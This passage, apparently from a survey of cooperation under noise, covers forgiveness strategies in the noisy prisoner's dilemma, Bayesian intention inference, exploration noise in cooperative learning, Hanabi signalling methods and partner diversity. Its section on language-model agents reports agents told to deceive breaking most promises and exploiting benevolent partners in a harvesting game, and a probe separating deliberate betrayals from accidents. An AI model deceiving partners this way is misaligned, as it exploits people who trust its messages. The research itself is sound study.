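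*Contrition* relies on the player that made the mistake to restore cooperation. If A defects by accident, A accepts one retaliation from B without answering it, and both cooperate from then on. This works only if A finds out that its own move went wrong.

*Win-stay lose-shift*, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. If two cooperating players both use it and A defects by accident, A gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation.

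The table shows the long-run average when both players follow the same rule. The last column shows what a player that always defects would earn against that rule without noise.

| Rule | Average at δ = 0.01 | Average at δ = 0.1 | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 0.1 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 1.4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.74 | 2.33 |
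| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.81 | 1 |
| Always try to cooperate | 2.99 | 2.89 | 5 |

Contrition works best here and doesn't invite exploitation, but it requires an agent to recognise its own mistakes, and a robot with a faulty gripper may not know that it left a pallet behind. Win-stay lose-shift recovers quickly when both partners use it, but a constant defector earns as much against it as a cooperator would. An agent can be generous without knowing who made the mistake, but someone has to choose g, the probability of forgiving a defection.

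### Waiting to see whether it happens again

These rules treat every opponent alike. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, wrote a program that learns its opponent's habits and treats a break in an established habit as an accident until it recurs. The program works as follows:

1. It keeps four rules, which predict the opponent's next move after each of the four possible outcomes. It starts by assuming that the opponent plays tit-for-tat.
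2. If the opponent has responded to an outcome in the same way several times running, the program treats that response as certain. If the response varies, it estimates a probability and gives each round three quarters of the weight of the one after it.
3. When the opponent breaks a rule that the program treats as certain, the program keeps the rule but counts the violation. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero.
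4. If the count exceeds a threshold, which was 4 in the best version, the program concludes that the opponent has changed and learns its new behaviour.

The program then computes a best reply to the predicted opponent. Au, Kuter and Nau explain in *Planning for Interactions among Autonomous Agents* that this is fast because the predicted move depends only on the last outcome, so the planner has to consider four situations per round instead of every possible history. The program looks 60 rounds ahead, makes the first move of its plan, and then plans again.

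A weighted average alone would not be enough, because accidents sometimes come in clusters. At δ = 0.1, a 200-round game has an 84% chance of containing two accidents in a row and a 16% chance of containing three. An average that discounts old rounds fast enough to detect a real change would also react to such a cluster. Being slow to react also helps the program after its own accidents. If it defects by accident and a tit-for-tat opponent retaliates once, it treats the retaliation as another accident and keeps cooperating.

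Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 competition with 165 programs, 10% noise and games of 200 rounds. Seven finished in the top ten. The best came third with an average of 408 points per game, while tit-for-two-tats came 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd, both with about 388. The two programs above it scored 434 and 414, but each had 19 teammates that recognised it by a prearranged sequence of moves and then let it exploit them. The two teams, leaders included, averaged only 380 and 352.

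The next table shows how often each outcome occurred against the 105 programs that did not belong to such teams. The payoffs in the last column follow from these percentages.

| Program | Both cooperate | Only the opponent defects | Only the program defects | Both defect | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
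| Au and Nau's best version | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |

Au and Nau's program cooperated with its opponents about as often as tit-for-two-tats did, but opponents exploited it less.

Its success depended on opponents with clear habits, which most of the competition's programs had. Au and Nau also point out that a "hypocrite" could exploit it by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defecting on purpose. If those defections are about as rare as accidents, no method based only on the moves can tell which ones were deliberate.

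### When one defection is probably an accident

Counting violations avoids the question of how likely an accident is. Bayes' rule answers it directly. Let p be the probability, before B moves, that B intends to cooperate in this round. If A then sees a defection, the probability that it was an accident is

P(meant to cooperate | defected) = δp / [δp + (1 − δ)(1 − p)]

This is above one half only if δp exceeds (1 − δ)(1 − p), which simplifies to

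p > 1 − δ

So at δ = 0.1, A should blame an accident only if it was already more than 90% sure that B would try to cooperate. The probability that it was an accident is 0.68 if p was 0.95, and 0.31 if p was 0.8. When accidents are rarer, A has to have been more confident in B beforehand, and p has to be above 0.99 when δ = 0.01.

When δ = 0.1, each defection divides the odds that B still means to cooperate by 9. If A thought there was a 1% chance that B had switched to constant defection, three defections in a row would make the switch more likely than not. The best version of Au and Nau's program waited for five, a long delay by this standard. They justify the delay on the grounds that tolerating a real change for a few rounds loses a few points, while retaliating against an accident can end cooperation that is hard to restore. The best time to retaliate therefore depends on the harm from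 each error as well as on which explanation is more probable.

Some strategies use the estimate without a cut-off. *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) defines *Bayesian tit-for-tat*, in which a player estimates how likely its opponent is to cooperate and then cooperates with the same probability. So a single accident changes the player's behaviour only as much as it changes the estimate.

### Hidden intentions against observed actions

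Mahadew and Shock tested whether reasoning about intentions helps an agent that has to learn how its opponent behaves. One of their two agents keeps a probability for each pair of intended moves and treats the moves it sees as noisy evidence of them. The other assumes that every move it sees was intended. Both agents count how the opponent responds to each outcome and plan three to five rounds ahead. They choose moves by *active inference*, which values an action for both its expected payoff and the information it is expected to provide.

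Each agent played against tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and a copy of itself. Mahadew and Shock ran each combination 30 times for 5,000 rounds, at noise levels from 0 to 0.25.

Against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred intentions had a steady advantage that disappeared only at δ = 0.25, but the advantage looks small. In the shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to choose the agents' settings, both agents averaged 2.57 points per round at δ = 0.1, although the one that inferred intentions achieved mutual cooperation in 63% of rounds and the other in 57%. The best reply to tit-for-tat at that noise level, trying to cooperate every time, earns 2.64 points per round.

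Besides the right model of noise, the agents needed to value information and plan more than one round ahead to cooperate well. When Mahadew and Shock removed the value placed on information, neither agent reached 20% mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat at any noise level above zero, compared with 70% for the complete first agent at δ = 0.1. Agents that planned only one round ahead earned about 1 point per round even without noise, because tit-for-tat rewards cooperation one round later.

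When the first agent played a copy of itself, cooperation collapsed between δ = 0.10 and δ = 0.15, and the average payoff fell from 2.69 to 2.11. The second agent's performance declined gradually. The table shows what the first agent had learned by round 500 and its eventual rate of mutual cooperation.

| δ | Belief that cooperation will continue next round (p) | Chance that it lasts five rounds (p⁵) | Accidents correctly forgiven | Hostility wrongly forgiven | Mutual cooperation |
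|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.790 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.614 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.255 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.25 |

The two forgiveness columns come from a test over five rounds, the agent's planning horizon in these games. The test compares an opponent that means to cooperate throughout with one that means to defect throughout. At all three noise levels, the agent can attribute up to two defections in five to accidents and would rarely confuse the two kinds of opponent. So cooperation collapses because the agent no longer expects the other's good intentions to last, not because accidents become hard to recognise. The condition for forgiving a single defection gives the same result, since p is just above 1 − δ in the first two rows and well below it in the third.

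The agent's pessimism is accurate because its partner reasons the same way. A few accidents convince A that B has turned hostile, so A defects on purpose. B correctly concludes that A meant it and retaliates. Both agents record these defections, p falls further, and the next accident is harder to forgive. The same agent does well against tit-for-tat because tit-for-tat has no beliefs that could deteriorate like this.

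p⁵ closely matches the cooperation rate, but Mahadew and Shock caution that three points can't establish a general relationship. The noise level at which cooperation collapses also depends on the agents' settings. With initial beliefs that favoured reciprocity, the agents still cooperated in 71% of rounds at δ = 0.15, compared with 26% under uniform beliefs. In the shorter runs, updating the opponent model every 5 rounds instead of every 50 reduced cooperation at δ = 0.05 from 82% to 16%, because agents that learn quickly from each other's moves also learn quickly from accidental ones.

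Reasoning about intentions did not help against win-stay lose-shift. Both agents learned to exploit that strategy, but the agent that reasoned about intentions scored slightly lower because it took longer to give up on cooperation. Its advantage also largely disappeared in the stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator.

The main limitation is that Mahadew and Shock told only the first agent the true noise level, δ. They argue that an agent without a concept of intention could not use this number properly, but they also report that the second agent recovers much of the first one's advantage if its initial beliefs reflect the noise. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from representing intentions and how much from knowing δ. An agent that had to estimate δ during play would have a harder task, since frequent accidents and occasional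 hostility can look alike.

### Recognising justified retaliation

One accident need not start a feud if the player that slipped understands why the other retaliated. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built this understanding into an agent they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values

own payoff + q · other player's payoff

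where q is its belief that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. The other possibilities in the basic version are a selfish player, which values only its own payoff, and an altruist, which values both payoffs equally. The agent starts with q = 0.5 and divides the rest equally between the other two.

Suppose A and B take turns deciding whether to lose 1 point to give the other 3. A Reciprocator gives if 3q is above 1, which means q is above 1/3. With ε = 0.1, the planned choice has probability 0.95. If B slips and fails to give, the beliefs change as follows.

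| Move | Belief that B is a Reciprocator | Belief that A is a Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B keeps its point by accident | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| A keeps its point in return | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| B gives | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| A gives | 0.50 | 0.95 |

After B's slip, a Reciprocator in A's position would refuse to give, so A's refusal is no evidence against A. B therefore goes on giving, and cooperation resumes at once. If B ignored A's reason for refusing, its belief in A would fall to 0.09 as well, and neither would give again until another slip. (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' own error formula gives the planned action 1 − ε and each other action ε/m, so the probabilities add up to slightly less than 1. The difference hardly affects the beliefs.)

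A player could model the other's beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that both players have seen the same moves and know it, so they only have to track one shared set of beliefs.

Reciprocators were tested in simulated evolution, where successful strategies spread through a population of ten players. The players faced a new game each time, with different costs, benefits and numbers of options. With 2.5% errors, Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair met at least three times. When pairs met nine times, Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players at error rates up to about 30%. If players met only once but everyone could watch, Reciprocators still tolerated more than 20% errors in action. But at 7.5% errors in observation, selfish players took over, because an observer that misreads a move wrongly believes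 that others saw the same thing, which breaks the assumption of shared beliefs.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added standard rules such as tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Reciprocators were the most common type in nearly all the settings tested, and they sustained cooperation at error rates where constant defection would otherwise have won. However, the conditions were favourable, because the agent's list of hypotheses contained the types that took part and its error formula used the same ε that governed the players' mistakes.

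The Reciprocator also cooperates partly because it cares about the other player's payoff. Caring about that payoff is separate from predicting what the other player will do, and Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. Their agents give weight λ to the other's payoff and 1 − λ to their own. In a single round against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperating is better if λ is above 0.4. At λ = 0, agents that learned to predict their opponents cooperated hardly more than agents that did not. Cooperation lasted when both agents had the same high λ, but when one agent's λ was much higher, the other agent exploited it. Planning further ahead also greatly increased cooperation with tit-for-tat, as in Mahadew and Shock's experiment. Recognising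 an accident is therefore useful only if the agent has some reason to keep cooperating.

### Language models in noisy games

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had language-model agents play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.1. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model. They were told that players sometimes make unintended moves, but not how often. Some agents had neutral instructions to maximise their payoff, some were told to be benevolent, and others were told to deceive.

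In one game without messages, a neutral agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two agents then took turns retaliating, much like two tit-for-tat players, and eventually both defected every round until the end. Across all such games, neutral agents behaved most like versions of tit-for-tat that punish more harshly than the original.

When the agents could send each other one sentence per round, neutral agents' probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The messages helped because they were mostly honest. Neutral and benevolent agents almost always kept a promise to cooperate, while deceptive agents broke 84% of theirs. A message from an honest agent carried about 0.5 bits of information about its next move, compared with 0.02 bits for a message from a deceptive agent.

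Messages did more harm in a four-player game in which agents chose between harvesting apples and cleaning, which earned no points but kept the apples growing. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them. It often promised to clean and then harvested instead, while the others went on cleaning. An agent in the two-player game can punish a liar by defecting, but refusing to clean in the larger game would hurt everyone.

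Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, and it perfectly separated deliberate betrayals from accidentally broken promises. The agents' written reasoning did not reveal the difference. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the activations came from the point where the model outputs its chosen action, and the data contained only 25 accidents. An opponent could not use this method, since it sees only messages and moves.

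An apology is another possible sign that a defection was accidental. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a made-up outcome of a previous round, let them apologise, and recorded their next moves. The agents were four larger commercial models. No moves were randomly flipped, so the study tests whether apologies predict cooperation, not whether models recognise accidents. Apologies did not reliably predict cooperation. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after mutual cooperation, and Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other agent had exploited it but then kept defecting, even when its opponent cooperated. In a second experiment, agents could also compensate the other at their own expense. After one agent had defected against a cooperator, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led to mutual cooperation, but those from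 the other two models did not.

Language models can also be inconsistent without any added noise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how often six models departed from whichever standard strategy their play most resembled. The rates ranged from 7.3% of rounds for Grok 4.20 to 21.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano. The study treats these rates as estimates of the flip probability but describes it as only a coarse account of why a model departs from a rule. A model that consistently follows a strategy outside the standard set would also appear noisy. Choosing the closest strategy after only ten rounds can make an erratic model look more consistent than it is.

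A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by having a model write down its strategy in advance. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models described strategies in words, which were turned into programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. Since the program specifies the intended move, or its probability, a researcher can tell which moves were accidents, although the opponent still has to guess.

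## Training agents beside partners that make random moves

When several ε-greedy agents learn at the same time, each one actually does make random moves in order to explore, so its teammates learn to respond to a partner that sometimes moves at random. When training ends, the agents stop exploring, and each is left with a policy suited to partners that move more randomly than its teammates now do.

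### The climbing game

The climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced alongside the penalty game, shows how much this can matter. As in that game, each player picks one of three actions and both receive the same payoff:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| A plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Neither player knows the table or what the other player did, so each keeps a running average of what each of its own actions has earned. Early in training, both players choose almost uniformly at random, so A's three actions earn −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 on average, and B's earn −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both players come to prefer action 3, which earns them 5 instead of a possible 11. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this *relative overgeneralization*: an action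 looks good because it does reasonably well with any partner, rather than because it is part of the best joint plan.

Lowering ε helps, but only up to a point. Suppose both players plan action 3. If B sticks to its plan, A gains 1 by switching to action 2. If B moves at random, A loses 7.33 by switching. The best-reply threshold is therefore 1/8.33, and A switches only if B's ε is below 0.12. Once A plans action 2, B gains by switching to it too, but only if A's ε is below 0.081. If both players explore at the same rate and estimate their averages accurately, they end up here:

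| ε during training | A's plan | B's plan | Payoff once exploration stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.12 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.081 to 0.12 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| below 0.081 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

At ε = 0.1, a common setting, training ends with A choosing action 2 and B choosing action 3. B could then earn 1 more by switching, but it learned its policy while A still sometimes moved at random.

Claus and Boutilier saw the same climb from 5 to 6 to 7 in simulations where exploration gradually faded. They showed that, under suitable conditions, such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. To get from 7 to 11, both players would have to switch to action 1 together, since a player that switches alone gets −30. B's random moves matter far less when the players are already at the optimum. If B plans action 1, A should keep playing it unless B's ε is above 0.58.

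How quickly exploration fades also matters, and a schedule that works for one game can easily fail in another. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, varied this speed in the penalty game, using softmax exploration with a temperature (1/β) that started at 5,000 and was multiplied by a fixed factor each round. Over 3,000 rounds, learners reached a best joint action in 0% of runs with a factor of 0.9, 84% with 0.995, 97% with 0.997 and 73% with 0.998. With 0.998, the temperature was still about 12 when the runs ended, higher than the best payoff of 10, so the players were probably still exploring too much to settle.

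### Forgiving early failures

Learners can instead discount the bad results that a partner's exploration causes. The most extreme method, *distributed Q-learning*, ignores any payoff below the best one an action has produced so far. In the climbing game, A would then value its actions at 11, 7 and 5 and choose the first.

A learner that remembers only its best results does well only if bad results always come from the partner. In a harder version of the game, each payoff is a coin flip between two values with the same average as before. If both players choose action 2, they get 14 or 0, and if both choose action 1, they get 12 or 10. This learner prefers action 2, because 14 is more than 12.

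Wei and Luke's *lenient* learner starts out forgiving and becomes stricter. Each action has a temperature that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the learner uses it. The learner always counts good results, but it counts a disappointing one only with probability 1 − exp(−1/(θ · temperature)), where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. At θ = 1, this probability is 2% at the start and 39% after about 640 uses. By the time the learner counts most bad results, its partner should be making fewer random moves.

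The next table shows how many of 10,000 runs ended at the best joint action, after Wei and Luke tuned each method for each game.

| Both players use | Fixed payoffs | Coin-flip payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | 1,661 | 1,763 |
| Best result so far | 10,000 | 3,874 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,016 |

Both learners have to be lenient, however. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with a plain one in the fixed-payoff game, only 27 of 10,000 runs succeeded. They left the plain learner at its default settings, which may explain part of the drop. The main reason is probably that a plain learner abandons action 1 after a few payoffs of −30, and its lenient partner can't get the payoff of 11 alone.

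*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) found a similar split among learners with different attitudes to risk. They played a stag hunt, in which two players can hunt a stag together or each settle for a hare, with random noise added to the partner's strategy. Risk-seeking learners still chose the stag more than 92% of the time, compared with about 75% for a standard learner and about 10% for risk-averse learners.

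Exploration can also make learners abandon a good solution they have already found. In one of Wei and Luke's runs with coin-flip payoffs, both players rated action 1 highest after about 2,000 rounds. Continued exploration then lowered action 1's estimated value, and both players went back to action 3. Wei and Luke reduced this problem by having learners abruptly stop exploring once the temperature fell below 2.

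Larger teams encounter random moves more often, because the chance that at least one of n agents explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1, this is 0.19 for two agents and 0.65 for ten. Matignon and colleagues set ε to 0.0005 for a simulated surface on which 270 agents jointly push an object.

### How exploration blurs signals

Random moves also make an agent's actions less informative. The card game Hanabi is a good test of this because players have to interpret their teammates' actions. Two to five players cooperate to build five coloured piles of cards, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They can use a limited supply of hints to tell a teammate which of their cards have a particular colour or number, and good teams infer more from a hint than its literal content.

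Suppose a player plans to give a particular hint only if the teammate's oldest card is playable, which is true one time in 50. If the player never explores, the hint makes the teammate certain that the card is playable. If the player explores with ε = 0.1 and has 20 possible actions, the hint multiplies the odds by 0.905/0.005 = 181, which raises the probability from 0.02 to only 0.79. Playing the card would fail about one time in five, and a third failure ends the game with a score of zero. The hint therefore looks less useful during training than it would be between players that don't explore.

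*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) derived this blurring from the same slip formula that a planner uses to infer goals. As ε approaches 1, the belief after an action approaches the belief before it. An earlier Hanabi study dealt with the problem by setting ε to zero soon after training began, but this also ended exploration.

The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) lets agents explore during training while still showing teammates what they intended. At each turn, an agent produces two actions. The game carries out the exploratory one, and teammates see both that action and the one the agent would have taken without exploring. After training, ε is zero and the two actions are the same, so teammates can rely on the action they observe and need no extra channel.

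Hu and Foerster first tried this in a small game where players earn 8 points without communicating and up to 10 if the first player's action reveals a hidden card. Showing the intended action raised the average score from about 9.5 to 9.97. The table gives the Hanabi results, averaged over 13 training runs. The comparison agent is the same except that its teammates see only the executed action.

| Players | Score without SAD | Score with SAD | Perfect games without SAD | Perfect games with SAD |
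|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.83 | 23.87 | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3 | 23.71 | 23.69 | 41.2% | 41.1% |
| 4 | 23.03 | 23.27 | 23.6% | 29.4% |
| 5 | 21.18 | 22.06 | 2.3% | 7.2% |

The gain is clear with five players, small with two and absent with three. The gains may be modest partly because exploration was already rare. Hu and Foerster ran many games in parallel with different values of ε, none above 0.1, so the signals in most games had little noise to remove.

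### Reading past moves as random

SAD agents communicate well with their training partners, but their signals are often arbitrary. A hint about red cards might mean "play your newest card" in one training run and "discard" in another. When researchers paired SAD agents from separate runs, the average score fell from about 24 to 2.5.

*Off-belief learning* (OBL) prevents this by fixing in advance how agents interpret each other's past moves. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, start with a fixed policy π₀, such as choosing uniformly at random. They then train a new policy, π₁, which treats every past move as if it came from π₀ but expects everyone to follow π₁ from now on. The value of action a, given what the agent has seen (h), is

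Q(a | h) = Σ_s P(s | h, π₀) · [R(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · V₁(s′)]

where s is a possible full history of the game, hidden cards included, and V₁ is the value of continuing with π₁.

If π₀ is random, the agent infers nothing about what a teammate knows from the teammate's choice of action. It still uses the facts that the action reveals, so if a hint identifies a card as green, the agent knows the card is green. In terms of the slip model, the agent sets ε to 1 when it interprets past actions and to 0 when it predicts future ones.

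Hu and colleagues use a small game to show that both halves matter. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob can't. Alice can quit for 1 point, send a light signal at no loss, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Bob then gains 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, or quits for 0.5.

- *Ordinary joint training.* Alice and Bob agree on a code for the light and earn 10. But half of all training runs settle on the opposite code, so players from different runs are as likely to lose 10 as to gain 10.
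- *Best reply to a random partner.* If Bob picks one of his three options at random, removing the barrier is worth −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 ≈ −4.8. Alice quits and earns 1.
- *Off-belief learning.* Bob would read nothing into the light, so signalling earns only 0.5. But Alice expects him to guess correctly once he sees the pet. She removes the barrier, and they earn 5 whichever runs they come from.

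Hu and colleagues prove that π₀ and the amount of softmax noise in π₁ determine a unique π₁. In principle, separate teams that use the same π₀ and amount of noise will therefore arrive at the same policy without agreeing on anything else. The proof requires players to take turns, so if they move simultaneously, the designer first has to put the moves in some order.

OBL can also be repeated. At level 2, agents interpret past moves as if they came from the level 1 policy, which already gives useful hints. Each higher level does the same with the policy below it. The next table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, with the last column showing scores with a program trained to imitate people's moves on a gaming website. *Other-play* is an earlier method that prevents agents from basing conventions on interchangeable features such as colours. In *k-level* training, each policy is a best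 reply to the one below it, starting from a random player.

| Training method | With its own copy | With an agent from another run | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| k-level | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

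The level 1 scores show how far a team can get in Hanabi without conventions. With the imitation player, most of the improvement beyond level 1 comes at level 2, the first level at which the agent assumes that past moves had a purpose. The SAD agents used a different network, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The imitation player can't adapt during a game as a person would, so the last column is only indirect evidence about human partners.

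### Do random partners prepare an agent for people?

A more common way to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners is to change the partners they train with, and the simplest change is to add random moves. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained its partner policies beside partners that took a random action 30% of the time, to make the policies robust. It then created partners of varying competence by setting their chance of a random action between about 5% and 95%.

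Random moves lead to situations that a competent partner would never cause, so the learner practises recovering from them. Varying ε between partners also teaches an agent with memory to recognise an unreliable one. With five actions, a deviation from the plan is 19 times as likely from a partner with ε = 0.95 as from one with ε = 0.05, while a planned move is 4 times as likely from the more reliable partner.

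Training with a single value of ε is riskier, because the learned policy is fitted to that value. At the warehouse crossing, A should wait if a collision is worse than 10/ε steps of delay. A robot trained with partners at ε = 0.3 would wait whenever a collision is worse than about 33 steps of delay. If its real partners have ε = 0.05, it should wait only when a collision is worse than 200 steps.

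Uniform slips also leave out persistent mistakes and habits. Suppose a person starts ten steps late. At ε = 0.1, each wait has probability 0.02, so a partner that slips at random would do this about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, and the learner would never see it. In *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026), a simulated robot learns to take a parcel from a partner that learns alongside it. Because the partner shares the robot's reward, it has no incentive to be slow. The researchers therefore added a start delay that the robot couldn't observe, which made the robot more robust to unfamiliar partners.

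Random moves also don't reproduce differences in partners' habits. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) separately trained a set of agents in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. When standing below a pot with an onion in hand, some agents tended to go left and others up to the pot. Adding random moves to one of these agents would make it deviate occasionally, but would not make it regularly take the other route.

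Zhang and colleagues then trained a new agent with the whole set, including copies saved early in training that served as less skilled partners. They also varied the kitchen layout and had the agent predict what would happen next. In games with 73 people on two unfamiliar layouts, this agent scored higher than all five alternatives, four of which had trained on those layouts. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the less skilled partners, because the method also changed the layouts and the training objective.

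*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) tested human-like limitations more directly by training agents with partners that reacted late and inconsistently. Over 96,000 episodes, it compared these agents with three other kinds, using simulated partners that, with one exception, the agents had not met. The agents trained with constrained partners scored 203 with partners from the family they had trained with and 267 with partners from other families. With the same change, the scores of agents from two standard methods that train with a population of partners fell by 35 and 48 points. Part of the rise probably reflects easier partners, since the other families had no built-in delays. Still, training with slow and erratic partners did not make the agents worse with competent ones.

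*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also provides some evidence from tests with people. Its agents, trained with a range of suboptimal partners, coordinated well with real Overcooked players and collided with them less often. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor the study of constrained partners included partners whose only mistakes were uniformly random moves, so the size of the advantage over training with such partners is still unknown.

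Training with more varied partners can help or hurt an agent's coordination with new ones. In *PopGen* (2026), larger and more varied sets of partners raised agents' scores with the worst unfamiliar partner, while the scores of agents trained only with themselves could fall to zero. But in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that their most varied set of partners in Overcooked produced agents that coordinated worse with new ones. A set that helped the agent learn to model its partners was more useful than one with more varied behaviour.

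That finding is also a reason to limit how often partners move at random in training. With five actions and ε = 0.1, a partner is 46 times as likely to step towards a shelf when that shelf is its goal as when another shelf is. At ε = 0.95 it is only 1.26 times as likely, so a learner gains little by working out where the partner is going.

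## Testing how far a result depends on the noise assumption

A planner seldom knows ε exactly, and other agents seldom make mistakes exactly as the slip model assumes. Using the wrong value of ε often does little harm if A only wants to know which goal is most likely. Assuming the wrong kind of mistake can do much more harm, and adjusting ε rarely corrects the error.

### What a wrong ε cannot change

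Suppose every candidate goal has exactly one best action at each step, and A starts with equal beliefs in all of them. If n_g of the T observed moves were best for goal g, the slip model gives

P(moves | g) = (1 − ε + ε/m)^(n_g) · (ε/m)^(T − n_g)

For any ε between 0 and 1, the planned move is more probable than any other single move, so this probability rises with n_g. The goal that fits the most moves therefore leads, whatever value of ε A assumes. The log-odds between two goals equal λ times the difference between their counts, and ε affects only λ.

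A's confidence can still be badly wrong. Say B's true ε is 0.5 and A assumes 0.01. After one step east, A is 99.8% sure of the east shelf when it should be 86% sure. It picks the right shelf as often as an observer who knows the true ε, but it expects to be wrong one time in 500 and is actually wrong about one time in seven.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in softmax models, a wrong β likewise changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. They keep their order, but comparing them with a quantity in fixed units, such as A's own penalty for waiting, would give a wrong result.

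### Where the value of ε matters

When A starts with unequal beliefs, ε can decide which goal leads. Suppose again that B goes to the east shelf on one trip in a hundred. The east shelf takes the lead after n more steps east than west if

(m/ε − m + 1)ⁿ > 99

where the term in brackets is the factor by which one step changes the odds.

| Steps east minus steps west | East shelf leads if ε is below |
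|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.70 |

The same limits apply if A starts at even odds but acts only when it is 99% sure, because moving from even odds to 99:1 takes as much evidence as moving from 1:99 to even odds.

Ties can reverse the ranking even when A starts with equal beliefs. Suppose one shelf lies due east of B and another lies six cells east and three north. East is the only best move for the first shelf, while north and east are equally good for the second. B takes four steps east and then one north. The step north fits only the north-east shelf. But each step east is about half as likely if B wants that shelf, because the model splits the planned probability between the two best moves. With five actions, the log-odds in favour of the north-east shelf are

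4 · ln{[(1 − ε)/2 + ε/5] / [1 − ε + ε/5]} + ln{[(1 − ε)/2 + ε/5] / (ε/5)}

| ε | Log-odds for the north-east shelf | Belief in the north-east shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | −0.19 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.90 | 0.29 |

At low ε, a step north is almost impossible for a robot whose goal is the east shelf, so it outweighs the four steps east, whereas at high ε it could easily be a random move, and the four steps east determine the result. The favoured goal changes at ε ≈ 0.16, which is at the lower end of the range that Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimated for most decision rules in laboratory games. Someone observing people could therefore reasonably choose a value on either side. The result also depends on the even split, which many path planners don't follow.

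A candidate with no preference is the extreme case, since all five of its moves are tied. At ε = 0.1, the earlier path of seven steps east, two west and one wait is 44 times as likely from a robot heading for the east shelf as from one with no preference. At ε = 0.01, it is 14 times as likely from the robot with no preference, because three deviations from a plan are then so improbable. A very low ε can therefore lead A to conclude that a clumsy robot has no goal.

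### When one mistake lasts several steps

The slip model is most misleading when B's errors have a common cause. Suppose B wants the east shelf but misjudges the route and takes four steps west before turning round. If A treats these steps as independent slips at ε = 0.1, they multiply the odds against the true goal by 46⁴, or about 4.5 million.

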